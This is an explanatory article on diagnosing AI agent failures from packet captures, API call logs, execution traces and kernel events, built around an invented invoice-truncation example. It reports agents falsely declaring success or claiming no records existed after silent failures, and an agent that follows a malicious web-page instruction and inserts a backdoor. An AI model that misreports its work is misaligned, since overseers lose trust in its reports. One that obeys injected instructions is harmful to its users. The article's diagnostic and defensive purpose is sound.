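# Packet Captures, API Logs and Execution Traces in the Diagnosis of AI Agents

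## How an agent handles a request and where records arise

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model. Companies and researchers use agents to write software, search databases and handle office work. When an agent gives a wrong answer or does something nobody wanted, the people who run it look for the cause in records that arise around the model: captures of network traffic, logs of requests to the model, traces of the program's steps, and events from the operating system. They need these records because the model itself consists of large arrays of numbers, which a programmer cannot follow like instructions.

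The harness is the program around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven harnesses, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest harness has about 100 lines of code and the largest have around a million. All eleven determine what the model receives and what happens to its output, and many failures that look like model errors begin at these steps.

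### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. Other harnesses differ in detail but follow the same order.

1. The harness builds the context, which is all the text and data the model receives in one model call. In Codex this includes general instructions, a definition of each available tool, a note on what the agent may read and write, the current working directory and finally the user's message.
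2. The harness sends the context to the model and receives a response. One such request with its response is a model call. The response contains either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is an action that the model requests in structured form. In Bolin's example the model requests a tool named "shell" with a command that prints the contents of a file.
3. The harness runs the tool call. The model only produces text, so it takes a program to open the file, query the database or send the email. (A few tools, such as the web search that OpenAI offers, run on the provider's side.)
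4. The harness adds the tool call and its result to the context and goes back to step 2.

One request from a user can lead to hundreds of rounds. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, so every new context normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The model's only information about earlier calls is what the harness sends back to it. If the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, and the model continues from that.

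This gives the harness a good deal of influence over step 4. A tool may return far more text than the model can usefully take in, so most builders set some limit. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex has a setting for how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) to store per tool output, with 12,000 as the example value. The harness described in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after every tool result whether the context has passed a threshold, and condenses the context if it has. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that a harness builder has to make, including how to handle tool results. Joshi's rule is that results should be non-empty, bounded in size and kept, though Joshi's own harness failed that item of the checklist.

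### The invoice run

In a simple, invented example, a user asks an agent for the total of the unpaid invoices from March. The harness sends the model the question and the definition of a tool that looks up invoices. The model responds with a tool call for the unpaid March invoices, and the harness runs it.

The tool returns 73 invoices of 1,000 euros each. Each invoice takes up about 200 bytes, so the result is about 14,600 bytes long. The harness limits each tool result to 10,000 bytes, so it keeps the first 50 invoices and drops the rest without adding a notice. It puts these 50 into the next context, and the model adds them up and answers that the total is 50,000 euros. The correct total is 73,000 euros. The run consists of two model calls and one tool call, and no step produces an error message.

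Real harnesses also cut tool results before the model receives them. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined 720 runs of an agent that looks for the causes of computer faults in Linux kernel traces. The harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, even though the largest input in any run filled only 5.75% of what the model could accept. Whether a field reached the model depended on its position in the text. Among the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls, and another, later in the same text, in 4.7%.

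That is one harness with an unusually tight limit, and the rate elsewhere can be much lower. *TurnCost* (2026) counts 518 truncation markers in 56,164 tool results from coding agents, or 0.92%. This count misses any cut that leaves no marker, such as the one in the invoice run. The marker's wording also seems to affect what the agent does next. When the harness added advice on how to recover, such as narrowing the search, the agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of cases, against 44.0% after a bare marker. Agents seem much less inclined to ask for the missing part itself. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) reports that no agent in the session logs it covers ever requested the second portion of a truncated response.

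### Why the answer and the status code are not enough

If an agent answers "The total is 50,000 euros" when the right figure is 73,000, the answer alone doesn't show which of at least three possible errors occurred. The tool may have returned only 50 of the 73 invoices, the harness may have received all 73 and passed on only 50, or the model may have received all 73 and added them up wrongly.

The status code, the usual technical sign of success, does not help either. Programs that communicate over the web attach one to each response, and "200 OK" means that the server accepted the request and returned a response normally. Monitoring tools commonly count a request as successful if it has this code and an acceptable response time. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that this definition has no connection to whether the system did the task correctly. In the invoice run, every response could carry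 a 200 because the harness made its cut after the tool's response had arrived, and status codes do not cover that step.

A response that comes with a 200 can also be wrong. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four nearly identical queries to a commercial people-search service, asking for vice presidents at companies within a range of sizes. The service returned 28,417 results for "vp", the spelling it expects, and none for "vice_president". When a hyphen replaced the comma in the size range, it returned 160,884, the same number as for the query with no size range, which shows that it had discarded the condition. All four responses came with a 200 and no error.

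*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports tests of 15 public research services, 11 of which showed this behaviour. In the finding closest to the invoice run, when asked for more records per page than they allow, 6 of the 14 services that could be tested this way returned fewer records without an error. An invoice service that did the same could lead to the 50,000-euro answer even if the harness cut nothing.

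An agent may not notice or report that a service has failed. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models in a full agent loop against services that failed silently, the models detected the failure in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% of cases, they told the user that no matching records existed. An agent's statement that it has finished is also weak evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results from AppWorld, a test environment where a database shows whether the agent did the task. Among designs that give an explicit completion signal, the agent had declared success in 75.8% of failures. The harness can also record a false success. Joshi describes a case where the harness handles an error locally and stores the step as "completed", so the history looks healthy.

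### Where records arise

An investigator needs records from inside the run to tell which of the possible histories occurred. These records arise in four places, and each place's records help answer a different question.

- **The network.** A packet capture is a recording of the data units a computer sends and receives over a network. It can answer which machines the agent's computer communicated with, when, and how much data passed between them.
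- **The model interface.** An API call log records the requests that went to a model or another service and the responses that came back. It can answer what the harness sent to the model and what the model returned.
- **The harness.** An execution trace records one run as timed, nested steps, known as spans. It can answer which steps the program took, in what order, and which step led to which. Many harnesses also store a transcript: the ordered messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning text of the run.
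- **The operating system.** The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every program start, file access and network connection, and tools such as eBPF on Linux can report these events. They can answer what the agent's actions did to the machine.

The places where records arise differ in how much they depend on the harness. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and distinguishes recording built into the agent's own software from recording at its outer boundaries. Built-in recording has direct access to facts such as which agent made a call and for which task, but it covers only instrumented components. Recording at a boundary also captures activity in other components, but someone then has to work out which agent and step that activity belongs to. The review found few systems that combine the two.

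The difference between the harness's record and the operating system's is easiest to see when an agent runs a script. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that is told to tidy up some code, reads a malicious instruction on a web page and inserts a backdoor into the program. The harness records that a tool call named "execute script" succeeded, while the operating system records a process writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but someone with only one of them has no good way to tell this run from an ordinary one. Zheng and colleagues argue for recording at the network and kernel boundaries because those interfaces hardly change while agent software changes quickly, and because an agent can start other programs whose activity the harness does not record.

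### What the agent did, what it had, and why

People diagnosing a failure often treat three questions as one: what the agent did, what information it had at the time, and why the model chose that action.

In the invoice run, the agent made one lookup and reported 50,000 euros. At that point the model had a list of 50 invoices. Why it gave a total without checking that the list was complete is a separate question, which the description of the run does not answer. The tool's output contained 73 invoices, but the harness cut 23 of them before the list reached the model. An investigator who concludes that the model ignored those 23 will spend time rewording its instructions while the harness continues to cut the list.

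Records can encourage the mistake, because it is often unclear which side of the harness they describe. Sehgal and colleagues distinguish what a tool produced from what the harness delivered to the model. They note that an ordinary run log holds only the delivered version, so it cannot show what was lost on the way into the log. They could count the cuts in their own transcripts because those stored both versions. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a comparison without such transcripts, in which a coding agent's tool output was limited to either 100,000 or 30,000 bytes. An earlier version of the manuscript had concluded that truncation did not explain the agent's costs. The later version withdraws that conclusion, partly because the logs had kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could establish whether the 30,000-byte limit had ever cut anything.

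Knowing that information was missing does not prove that its absence caused the error. Sehgal and colleagues put the cut back into a repaired harness and held everything else fixed. The agent lost a median of 27 tool results per run, yet it named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs, against 14 of 15 without the cut. It found the answer by other routes, and the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. On a larger trace from a real deployment, where the culprit was less conspicuous, the agent found the right answer in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cutting harness. The difference is in the expected direction, but eleven runs are very few, and the researchers leave open whether the cut caused the drop in accuracy across their original 720 runs.

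Why the model chose as it did is the hardest question to answer from records. Wang and colleagues observe that agent logs often contain inputs, outputs and timings but much less often contain explanations of the agent's choices, and that even detailed records of operations do not show the reasons for them. Some models write reasoning text before they act, but how faithfully that text reflects the model's processing is disputed.

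The fault in the invoice run could lie with the harness, the tool or the model. The harness is the most obvious candidate, since it removed 23 invoices without leaving a notice. The tool can also be faulted for sending a bare list. If it had put "73 invoices" at the top, rather than at the bottom where it would have been cut, the figure would have contradicted the 50 invoices that followed. The model gave an unqualified total even though it had no grounds to think the list was complete, and a list cut at a fixed length often has a visibly broken end.

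A notice from the harness might not have changed the answer. Dip and colleagues found that seven models reported wrong counts in 74.0% of runs when a service failed silently, and in 70.1% when the harness attached a warning to the suspect result. Adding a short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" lowered the rate to 18.2%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. Those warnings concerned services that ignored part of a query, so the numbers may not carry over to a truncated list. But they suggest that the missing notice may not fully explain the error, because some models would probably have answered 50,000 euros even with one.

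## Network packet captures

A program such as tcpdump can capture an agent's network traffic without any changes to the agent's software. It copies each packet that passes through a network interface and writes it to a file with a timestamp. Harnesses nearly always encrypt their traffic to a model provider, however, so the messages in the file are unreadable without the keys.

### From packets to a model call

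An analyst has to work through four stages to get from the file to a model call.

1. **Packets.** A packet typically carries up to about 1,460 bytes of data. Its headers give the addresses and port numbers of the two machines, so anyone with the file can see its size, direction and time.
2. **Connections.** The analyst groups packets that share the same pair of addresses and ports, puts them in order and discards duplicates. This gives the start and end of each connection and the number of bytes that went each way. The opening messages of TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, usually contain the server's name in readable form. They also differ from one client program to another. *JA3* and *JA4*, two fingerprints that *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) mentions, characterise the software library that opened the connection.
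3. **HTTP requests.** HTTP is the protocol in which the harness sends requests to a model or a web service. A request has a path, headers and usually a body, and the response has a status code. TLS encrypts all of these. Without the keys, an analyst can only guess from pauses and changes of direction where one request ends and the next begins, and some connections carry several requests at once.
4. **Model calls.** The body of a request to a model provider is structured text that contains the model's name and the context. The response often arrives in many small pieces, which the analyst joins to recover the model's message or tool call.

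TLS hides the content at the last two stages but hardly changes its size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for modern TLS encryption:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Here C is a small constant overhead. The length of an encrypted message therefore gives the length of the original fairly closely.

### The invoice run by size alone

Suppose the invoice service is on another machine, and someone captured the traffic of the agent's computer during the invoice run without any decryption keys. After the first model call, the capture shows a short request to the invoice service and a response of about 14,600 bytes, which fills slightly more than ten packets. The second request to the model provider follows, and it is about 10,000 bytes larger than the first, plus perhaps a few hundred bytes for the tool call.

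A harness that resends the whole conversation adds only new material to each request, so this growth measures how much of the tool's result it passed on. The whole result would have added at least 14,600 bytes. About 4,600 bytes are missing, or 23 invoices at 200 bytes each. If the service had returned only 50 invoices, it would have sent about 10,000 bytes. If the model had received all 73 and added them up wrongly, the second request would have been larger. The sizes fit neither explanation, which suggests that the fault is in the harness.

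The analyst still can't tell whether the text was cut off or the harness shortened every invoice by a third, since either could remove 4,600 bytes. Small differences in byte counts are also unreliable. In *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026), exchanges between agents took up more bytes in the packet capture than in the application's own count.

Compression can invalidate the comparison. Web services often compress their responses, and a list of similar invoices compresses well, so the 14,600 bytes might cross the network as 3,000 bytes. If the harness sends the next model request uncompressed, that request would still grow by 10,000 bytes, and an analyst who didn't know about the compression might conclude that the harness had added text. If the harness compresses its requests too, neither figure gives the length of the original text.

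A provider can cache the processed form of a context to save computation, but, as *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* points out, the client may still send all the bytes. In that case the inference still works. The inference needs adjusting if the provider stores the conversation and the harness sends only the new part, because the second request then contains about 10,000 bytes in total and may be smaller than the first. If the harness already has the invoice list from an earlier run, no data arrives from the service.

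When a harness condenses a long conversation, the growth in request size also stops reflecting the tool's result. This should be fairly easy to notice. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses coding-agent sessions, reports that the input grew at most steps, so a request that suddenly shrinks is a likely sign of condensing.

### What streamed responses give away

The invoice inference works because the analyst already knows what the agent was doing. Several research groups, mostly concerned about privacy, have tested how much an outsider could learn from encrypted traffic. Their results also indicate how much an investigator can learn without the decryption keys.

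Much of the leakage comes from streaming. A model produces its response one token at a time, and many providers send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. If every token travels in its own message, subtracting the constant overhead from each message's size gives the token's length. An answer that begins "The total is" might appear as lengths of 3, 6 and 3, counting the spaces. The gaps between messages also leak information, because they depend on the model, the server and the techniques the provider uses to speed up generation.

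In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University reconstructed the text of responses from sequences of token lengths. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Cloudflare, whose gateway carries traffic for several model providers, responded with a fix that, according to McDonald and Bar Or, adds random text of varying length to each streamed token. Other providers have since added padding or grouped several tokens into one message, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the 2024 attack as ineffective under current conditions.

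McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried the easier task of detecting whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it, sent each version 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. For each response, they recorded the sequence of message sizes and the time between messages. They trained three kinds of classifier and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

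The classifiers' score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% if a classifier ranks every target conversation above every other one. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models and 71.2% for the model that leaked least. For most models, classifiers scored higher using packet sizes than using timings. With Mistral's large model, one classifier scored 100.0% on sizes alone and 64.3% on timings alone.

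McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, a classifier set to catch between 5% and 20% of the target conversations would have raised no false alarms. This is a projection from a much smaller test set, and they advise reading it conservatively. The test used single questions on one topic, so it differs greatly from an agent's run with hundreds of model calls.

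OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, all before the paper appeared. Some other providers declined or never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, explains that OpenAI and later Microsoft added random text to each streamed response in a field named "obfuscation", and that Mistral added a similar field named "p".

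The padding weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. On a Microsoft-hosted model, it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, although the paper gives no new precision estimates for the padded traffic. Grouping five tokens into one message lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 98.2% to 94.8%, and injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Grouping lowered the score much more on most of the other models tested.

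Padding makes it harder for an investigator to estimate how much text a streamed response contains from its size. These measures apply to responses, so they don't affect the growth of the second request in the invoice run.

### Inferring what an agent is doing

Agents produce more varied traffic patterns than chatbots because they alternate between model calls and tools. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded the traffic between users and agents that ran on a provider's servers. When an agent generated an image, for example, the traffic began with text, paused, and ended in a large burst of data. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified the right agent among 50 in 86.7% of cases. The prompts were designed to trigger each agent's special functions, so everyday use would probably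 be harder to classify.

In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked under conditions closer to an investigator's. They ran agents on their own machines, captured the packets and used the session logs to label what the agent was doing at each point. They then tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on the dataset, which covers 3,114 runs of 20 tasks.

The methods did worse as the questions became more specific. The best method correctly identified which of five broad kinds of task a run belonged to in 72.7% of cases, and the weakest in 43.1%. The researchers then had eight of the methods assign individual steps to 47 groups, such as searching or writing code, and accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%. That is far above chance, but an investigator relying on these methods would still get most steps wrong. An AI model assigned the step labels used to score the methods, so some of the errors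 may be in the labels.

The same study shows that high accuracy can be misleading. Of the 209 test runs, 189 were ordinary work, so a method that called every run ordinary would have been 90.4% accurate. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at distinguishing misuse from ordinary work, but seven found fewer than half of the misuse runs. Attacks on websites were easiest to detect because they cause unusual traffic. Four methods missed every run in which the agent wrote malicious code, because the traffic looks much like that of normal programming.

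Traffic patterns also depend on how the agents are organised. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, all using the same small model on the researchers' own server. A classifier identified the task from the traffic between the agents and the model in about 86% of cases. With only one agent's traffic, its accuracy was 66.5% when the agents talked to each other directly and 78.0% when a central planner coordinated them. Training it on one arrangement and testing it on the other reduced accuracy from 83% to 52%. A change to the harness could plausibly cause a similar drop in accuracy for a classifier that an operator had trained on the old version.

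These methods best suit someone without access to the agent, such as a network administrator looking for unapproved use. They sort traffic into predefined categories, and none of them could show that an agent had totalled 50 of 73 invoices. An operator who needs to know the messages' contents has to decrypt them.

### Two ways to read one's own traffic

An operator who controls the agent's computer can have the client export its session keys, or put an intercepting proxy between the agent and the provider. (A third way, reading the text inside the TLS library before encryption, belongs with operating-system events.)

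**Exporting session keys.** The client and server agree on fresh keys for each TLS connection. Many TLS libraries can write these keys to a file, often when the operator sets the environment variable `SSLKEYLOGFILE` before starting the program. Wireshark, a program for analysing captures, can use this file to decrypt the captured packets. The agent still connects directly to the provider, so the method works even when the client accepts only one particular certificate. It also works with HTTP/3, the newest version of the web protocol, if the client exports the keys and the analysis program supports the protocol.

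Decryption requires the client to export its TLS keys, however, and programs written in Go, for instance, do this only if their developers have added code for it. If the client didn't save the keys, nobody can obtain them later, and in the current version of TLS the server's private key can't be used to decrypt the traffic instead. The capture must also include the start of the connection, because the analysis program uses the opening messages to match keys to packets.

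An intercepting proxy accepts the agent's connection and opens a second one to the provider. Each connection is encrypted separately, so the proxy can read and store everything that passes through it. The proxy has to present itself as the provider using a certificate it made, and the agent has to trust that certificate. *Intercept and analyze LLM traffic from AI coding tools*, the PyPI page for a small program of this kind, lists installing a certificate as the first step in capturing encrypted requests. Installing it on the operating system may not be enough, because some programs ignore the system's list of trusted certificates and use their own.

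A proxy fails if the client has a pinned certificate, meaning it accepts only a certificate or key fixed in advance. The client refuses the connection and the agent stops working, so the operator notices. Failures with HTTP/3 can be harder to notice, because it uses a different transport protocol from earlier versions and many proxies don't handle it, so requests may bypass the proxy unrecorded. Blocking HTTP/3 at the firewall usually makes the client fall back to an older version.

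The same gap appears if nobody has configured a program to use the proxy. *Local proxy & autoconfig*, part of the documentation for the monitoring product Wazuh, warns that a passive agent monitors nothing until something routes traffic to it. Wazuh supplies a command that changes the settings of AI tools on a machine, but it usually has to be run once for each person whose tools the operator wants to record. A proxy also sits in the path of every request, so it can delay or alter what it records.

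Key export is better than a proxy where the client supports it. If a key is missing, the encrypted connection still appears in the capture, so the analyst can see that something is missing, whereas a request that bypasses the proxy leaves no entry in the proxy's log. *ShieldNet* (2026), a system for detecting malicious tools, uses both a proxy and a packet capture. The proxy records the method, host, path and status of each request, and the capture preserves the lower-level network behaviour. An operator could also compare the two records to find connections that bypassed the proxy.

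Decrypted traffic from the invoice run would show that the invoice service's response contained 73 invoices and the next model request contained 50. The sizes alone are only indirect evidence of this difference.

### Rebuilding model calls from readable traffic

Decrypted packets need further processing to produce a readable account of an agent's run. Heron, an open-source program from the network-monitoring company Netis, automates this processing. It sends all packets of a connection to the same worker process, reassembles the HTTP requests and streamed responses, and identifies which provider's format they use. It then extracts the messages and tool calls, and joins successive model calls into an agent turn, which runs from the user's request through the tool calls to the final response.

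The last step requires some inference because separate HTTP requests may not share an identifier, though a program can match the text that each context repeats from the previous one. Heron has specific rules for Claude Code, Codex and Hermes and general rules for other agents, so the grouping is presumably less certain for harnesses without specific rules.

Heron's packet capture doesn't decrypt traffic, so the operator has to install it where the traffic is already readable, such as on the server that runs the model or behind the gateway that removes the encryption. Netis tells users of *TokenScope*, apparently an earlier version of the same program, to capture the server's internal port and never port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. This suits a company that runs its own models, but one that buys access from a provider needs its own gateway or Heron's newer mode, which reads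 the text inside the TLS library.

The agent's requests don't pass through Heron as they would through a proxy, so they continue if Heron crashes. A capture can also contain model calls that the user never sees. The Netis team reports on Product Hunt that about 73% of Claude Code's turns on the Opus model came from background security monitoring. This is a vendor's figure from its own production traffic. Heron now filters these turns out automatically, and an investigator should know about such a filter before counting model calls.

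Readable captures can contain passwords and customer data, so they need protection. Netis acknowledges that Heron does not automatically remove this data before export.

### What a capture misses

Even a decrypted packet capture misses actions that produce no network traffic. If a tool is a function inside the harness, its input and output stay in memory. Other tools run as separate programs on the same machine and exchange data with the harness through a local pipe, an operating system channel between two programs. Many tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, work this way. Wazuh's *Endpoint agent* describes a wrapper for this traffic alongside the proxy for model calls, because the proxy would miss it. If the invoice tool read a local file and returned the contents through a pipe, the 14,600 bytes would not appear in the capture,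 and the analyst would have only the growth of the second request as evidence.

Some programs on the same computer communicate through its network software. Their packets pass through the loopback interface, which connects the machine to itself, so a capture on the Wi-Fi or Ethernet interface doesn't include them.

Packet captures on the agent's computer also miss what tools do on the provider's servers. Li, Gao and colleagues observed that when Claude Code searched the web, the capture showed mainly traffic to the model provider, because the provider carried out the search. When the agent fetched a particular page itself, the capture also showed the lookup of the site's address and the download. Nobody can tell from the agent's computer which sites a provider-side search contacted. If the whole agent runs on someone else's servers, the customer cannot capture its model calls at all.

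A capture also doesn't identify the process that sent a packet. The headers give only a port number, and the operating system's record of which process used that port may be gone by the time anyone investigates. This matters most when several agents run on one machine or send their calls through the same gateway. The Netis team says on Product Hunt that Heron can still reconstruct the calls in that case but shouldn't attribute them to a specific process. If the gateway added an agent identifier to each request, an analyst who could read the requests could tell the agents apart.

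## API call logs

API call logs contain requests and responses as ordinary text, so an investigator can read what the model received without decrypting any traffic. Depending on who set up the logging, a log may hold every request in full or only one line per call with a time and a status code.

### The fields of a model call

A full log entry for the second model call in the invoice run would contain the fields below. Providers name them differently, but most have an equivalent for each.

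| Field | Second call of the invoice run | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same model requested and used | An unexpected model or version |
| System instructions | The harness's general instructions | Missing, outdated or conflicting instructions |
| Messages | The question, the tool call and 50 invoices | Information lost or changed on its way to the model |
| Tool definitions | One tool that looks up invoices | A missing tool or a misleading description |
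| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 | Settings that make answers vary between runs |
| Output | "The total is 50,000 euros" | A wrong answer or a malformed tool call |
| Stop reason | The model finished its turn | A refusal or an answer cut short |
| Token counts | About 4,400 in, 12 out | A context of unexpected size |
| Identifier and time | A unique string and a timestamp | Missing, repeated or misordered calls |

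A log entry often contains two model names, because the model that responds can differ from the one the client requested. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, has a separate field for each name in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Its example values are `gpt-4` for the request and `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version, for the response. If an agent starts failing although nobody changed the harness, an investigator can check whether the short name now points to a newer version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets clients retry a refused request on a fallback model, so two nearly identical requests in a row may belong to one step.

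System instructions and tool definitions usually stay the same throughout a run, and many logs omit them. OpenTelemetry makes recording instructions and messages optional because they can contain personal data, and it advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Without the definition of the invoice tool, nobody can check whether it included a warning that long results might be incomplete.

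The sampling settings control how the model chooses among possible next tokens. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to produce the same result but doesn't guarantee it.

The output field contains the model's message or tool call, but it may omit some of what the model wrote, since some providers withhold or summarise the reasoning text. The stop reason indicates whether the response was cut short. OpenAI lists four reasons for an incomplete response, including a limit on output tokens and a content filter. In the invoice run, the normal stop reason shows that the answer was not cut short, but it does not show whether the input was complete.

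Even when the log omits the text, the increase in token count between the two calls indicates how much of the list reached the model, much as request sizes do in a packet capture. At roughly three bytes per token, 50 invoices take up about 3,300 tokens, and 73 would take up about 4,900.

### Rebuilding and comparing contexts

With a full log, an investigator can rebuild the context of each model call and compare it with the one before. If the harness only appends new material, the contexts follow a simple rule:

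next context = previous context + model's response + tool results

Any departure from this rule shows where the harness, or a program between it and the model, changed something. The procedure has five steps.

1. Put the calls in order and separate conversations that ran in parallel. Timestamps, conversation identifiers and repeated text all help.
2. Assemble each context from the instructions, tool definitions and messages. Replace references with the text they stood for. A request to OpenAI, for example, can refer to a stored prompt template, and the investigator then needs the version in use at the time.
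3. Compare the size of the rebuilt context with the provider's token count. A large shortfall suggests that the log lacks something the model received.
4. Compare each context with the previous context, the model's response and the tool's own output. Mark whatever a program added, cut, summarised or reordered.
5. Find the program that made each change.

Additions often come from the harness, which may insert a reminder or the contents of a memory file and sometimes labels the new message as coming from the user. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can start subagents for parts of a task. In a subagent's transcript, messages with the role "user" can come from the parent agent. The role label is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the message.

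Earlier assistant messages in a request need a similar check. Anthropic notes that they do not have to come from Claude, because the client can write them itself. Comparing these messages with the logged responses shows whether the harness changed the model's output before sending it back.

Cuts are easy to find if a message appears in full in one request and is shorter in the next. If a message was cut before it was first sent, as in the invoice run, the cut can be found only by comparing the message with the tool's own output.

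When the harness or provider condenses a long history, a process called compaction, the log usually shows many messages suddenly replaced by one summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examined seven Claude Code sessions and found that every automatic compaction put the summary in place of the user's request and added an instruction to continue without asking further questions. Someone reading only the next API request could easily mistake the summary for the user's words.

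A compaction shortly before an error may not have caused it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists other possible causes, such as a tool that timed out or an agent that ignored evidence it still had. The average effect of compaction may also be small. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) compared an agent's next few actions with and without the latest compaction at 590 points. With the compaction, a combined measure of blocked and repeated calls was 0.35 higher on average, though 1.8 higher in one example. The agent's context was limited to 4,096 tokens, far less than most current agents have, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

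Reordering is harder to spot by eye, but the number of cached tokens can reveal it. Caches match a context from its start, so the count falls if the harness moves or edits something near the beginning. An expired cache also lowers the count, so the investigator still has to compare the texts.

### The second request in the invoice run

The log of the invoice run shows that the model requested the right invoices. The second request contains 50 complete invoices of 1,000 euros each, which add up to 50,000 euros. An investigator can therefore rule out that the model added wrongly or that the harness shortened every invoice.

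The model calls alone don't show why the list has 50 entries. The tool result is exactly 10,000 bytes long, which suggests a length limit in the harness. But 50 is also a round number, so the invoice service might have returned one page of 50 results. Runs with longer invoice records could help to distinguish the two explanations. A length limit would stop those lists at 10,000 bytes, with fewer than 50 entries, whereas a page limit would still produce 50.

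A log of the call to the invoice service contains all 73 invoices, which shows directly that the harness cut the list. Decrypted traffic would show the same. The investigator can then look for the setting or line of code responsible.

### When the provider holds part of the context

The procedure works best if every request contains the whole context. Anthropic's Messages API requires this, but OpenAI also offers an API that can store the conversation. When it does, each request contains only the new messages and the previous response's ID.

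If the invoice run used stored conversations, the second request would contain the 50 invoices without the user's question. The investigator would have to follow the identifiers back through several log entries to reconstruct the context. *OpenAI Responses API Reference*, a third-party summary, lists storing responses as the default, so text missing from the client's log may still be available from OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't carry instructions over from the previous response, so if the harness sent them only with the first call, the second call ran without them.

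The provider can also change the context after a request arrives. *OpenAI Responses API Reference* describes a setting that controls what happens when a conversation is too long for the model. The service returns an error if the setting is `disabled` and shortens the conversation if it is `auto`. When the service shortens a conversation, even a complete log of requests includes content that the model did not receive.

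Compaction on the provider's side causes a similar problem. OpenAI has a function that accepts a conversation and returns a compacted version. In Bolin's account of Codex, part of the compacted version is encrypted. The client can store that part and send it back in later requests, but an investigator can't read it to find out which details survived.

Caching doesn't change the context, but it can make token counts confusing. Some providers report cached tokens separately from new ones, and OpenTelemetry recommends including the cached tokens in the input total. For the second call in the invoice run, a provider might report 3,400 new tokens and 1,000 cached ones. An investigator who overlooked the cached tokens might conclude that the instructions were missing.

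If the provider runs a tool itself, the client never handles the raw result. The response may mention a web search and quote from its results without including everything the model read. If the provider had run the invoice lookup and cut the list, the client's log might not contain the full list to compare with the 50 invoices.

### Client, gateway and provider logs

A company can log model calls in its own harness or at a gateway, a server that forwards calls from many programs to one or more providers. The provider also keeps records. The three logs of the same call can differ because each records it at a different point.

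| Log | What this party alone can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The run and step behind each call, and tool results before the harness changed them | Changes by the gateway or provider |
| Gateway | Calls from many agents together, and its own choice of provider | Local tools and calls that bypass it |
| Provider | The context after its own truncation or compaction, and any reasoning text it withholds | Local tools and the full versions of results that the client cut |

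In the invoice run, the gateway and the provider would each have logged 50 invoices, because both received the list after the harness had cut it. Their matching logs would therefore not confirm that only 50 invoices existed. Of the three parties, only the client could have logged all 73.

The gateway's log is on another machine, so someone who takes over the agent's computer can't easily alter it. It can also show which provider handled a call. The client may record the wrong one because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. OpenTelemetry warns of this mismatch and suggests checking the model names and server address as well.

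An investigator can match entries across the three logs by the response identifier if each party has kept it. Anthropic also accepts optional request headers that identify the customer's workspace and the user the client is calling for. These help a provider distinguish the customers of a company that sends all its traffic through one account, provided the client fills them in correctly.

The client's log may contain far less than it could. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in which GPT-Researcher, a program that searches for information and writes summaries, produced a summary containing false information. The log recorded the user's task, the research plan, links to web pages and requests to the model provider, but the only result recorded for each request was "200 OK".

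The analyst used this log to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages. That left the program's knowledge base, a collection of documents it could search. But the log didn't identify the document or the function that had loaded it, and the source code contained 1,518 function calls that might have been responsible. Cai and colleagues estimate that checking them by hand would take hours. If the log had included the full model requests, the analyst could have searched them for the false statement and perhaps found the document's name beside it.

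### Session files on disk

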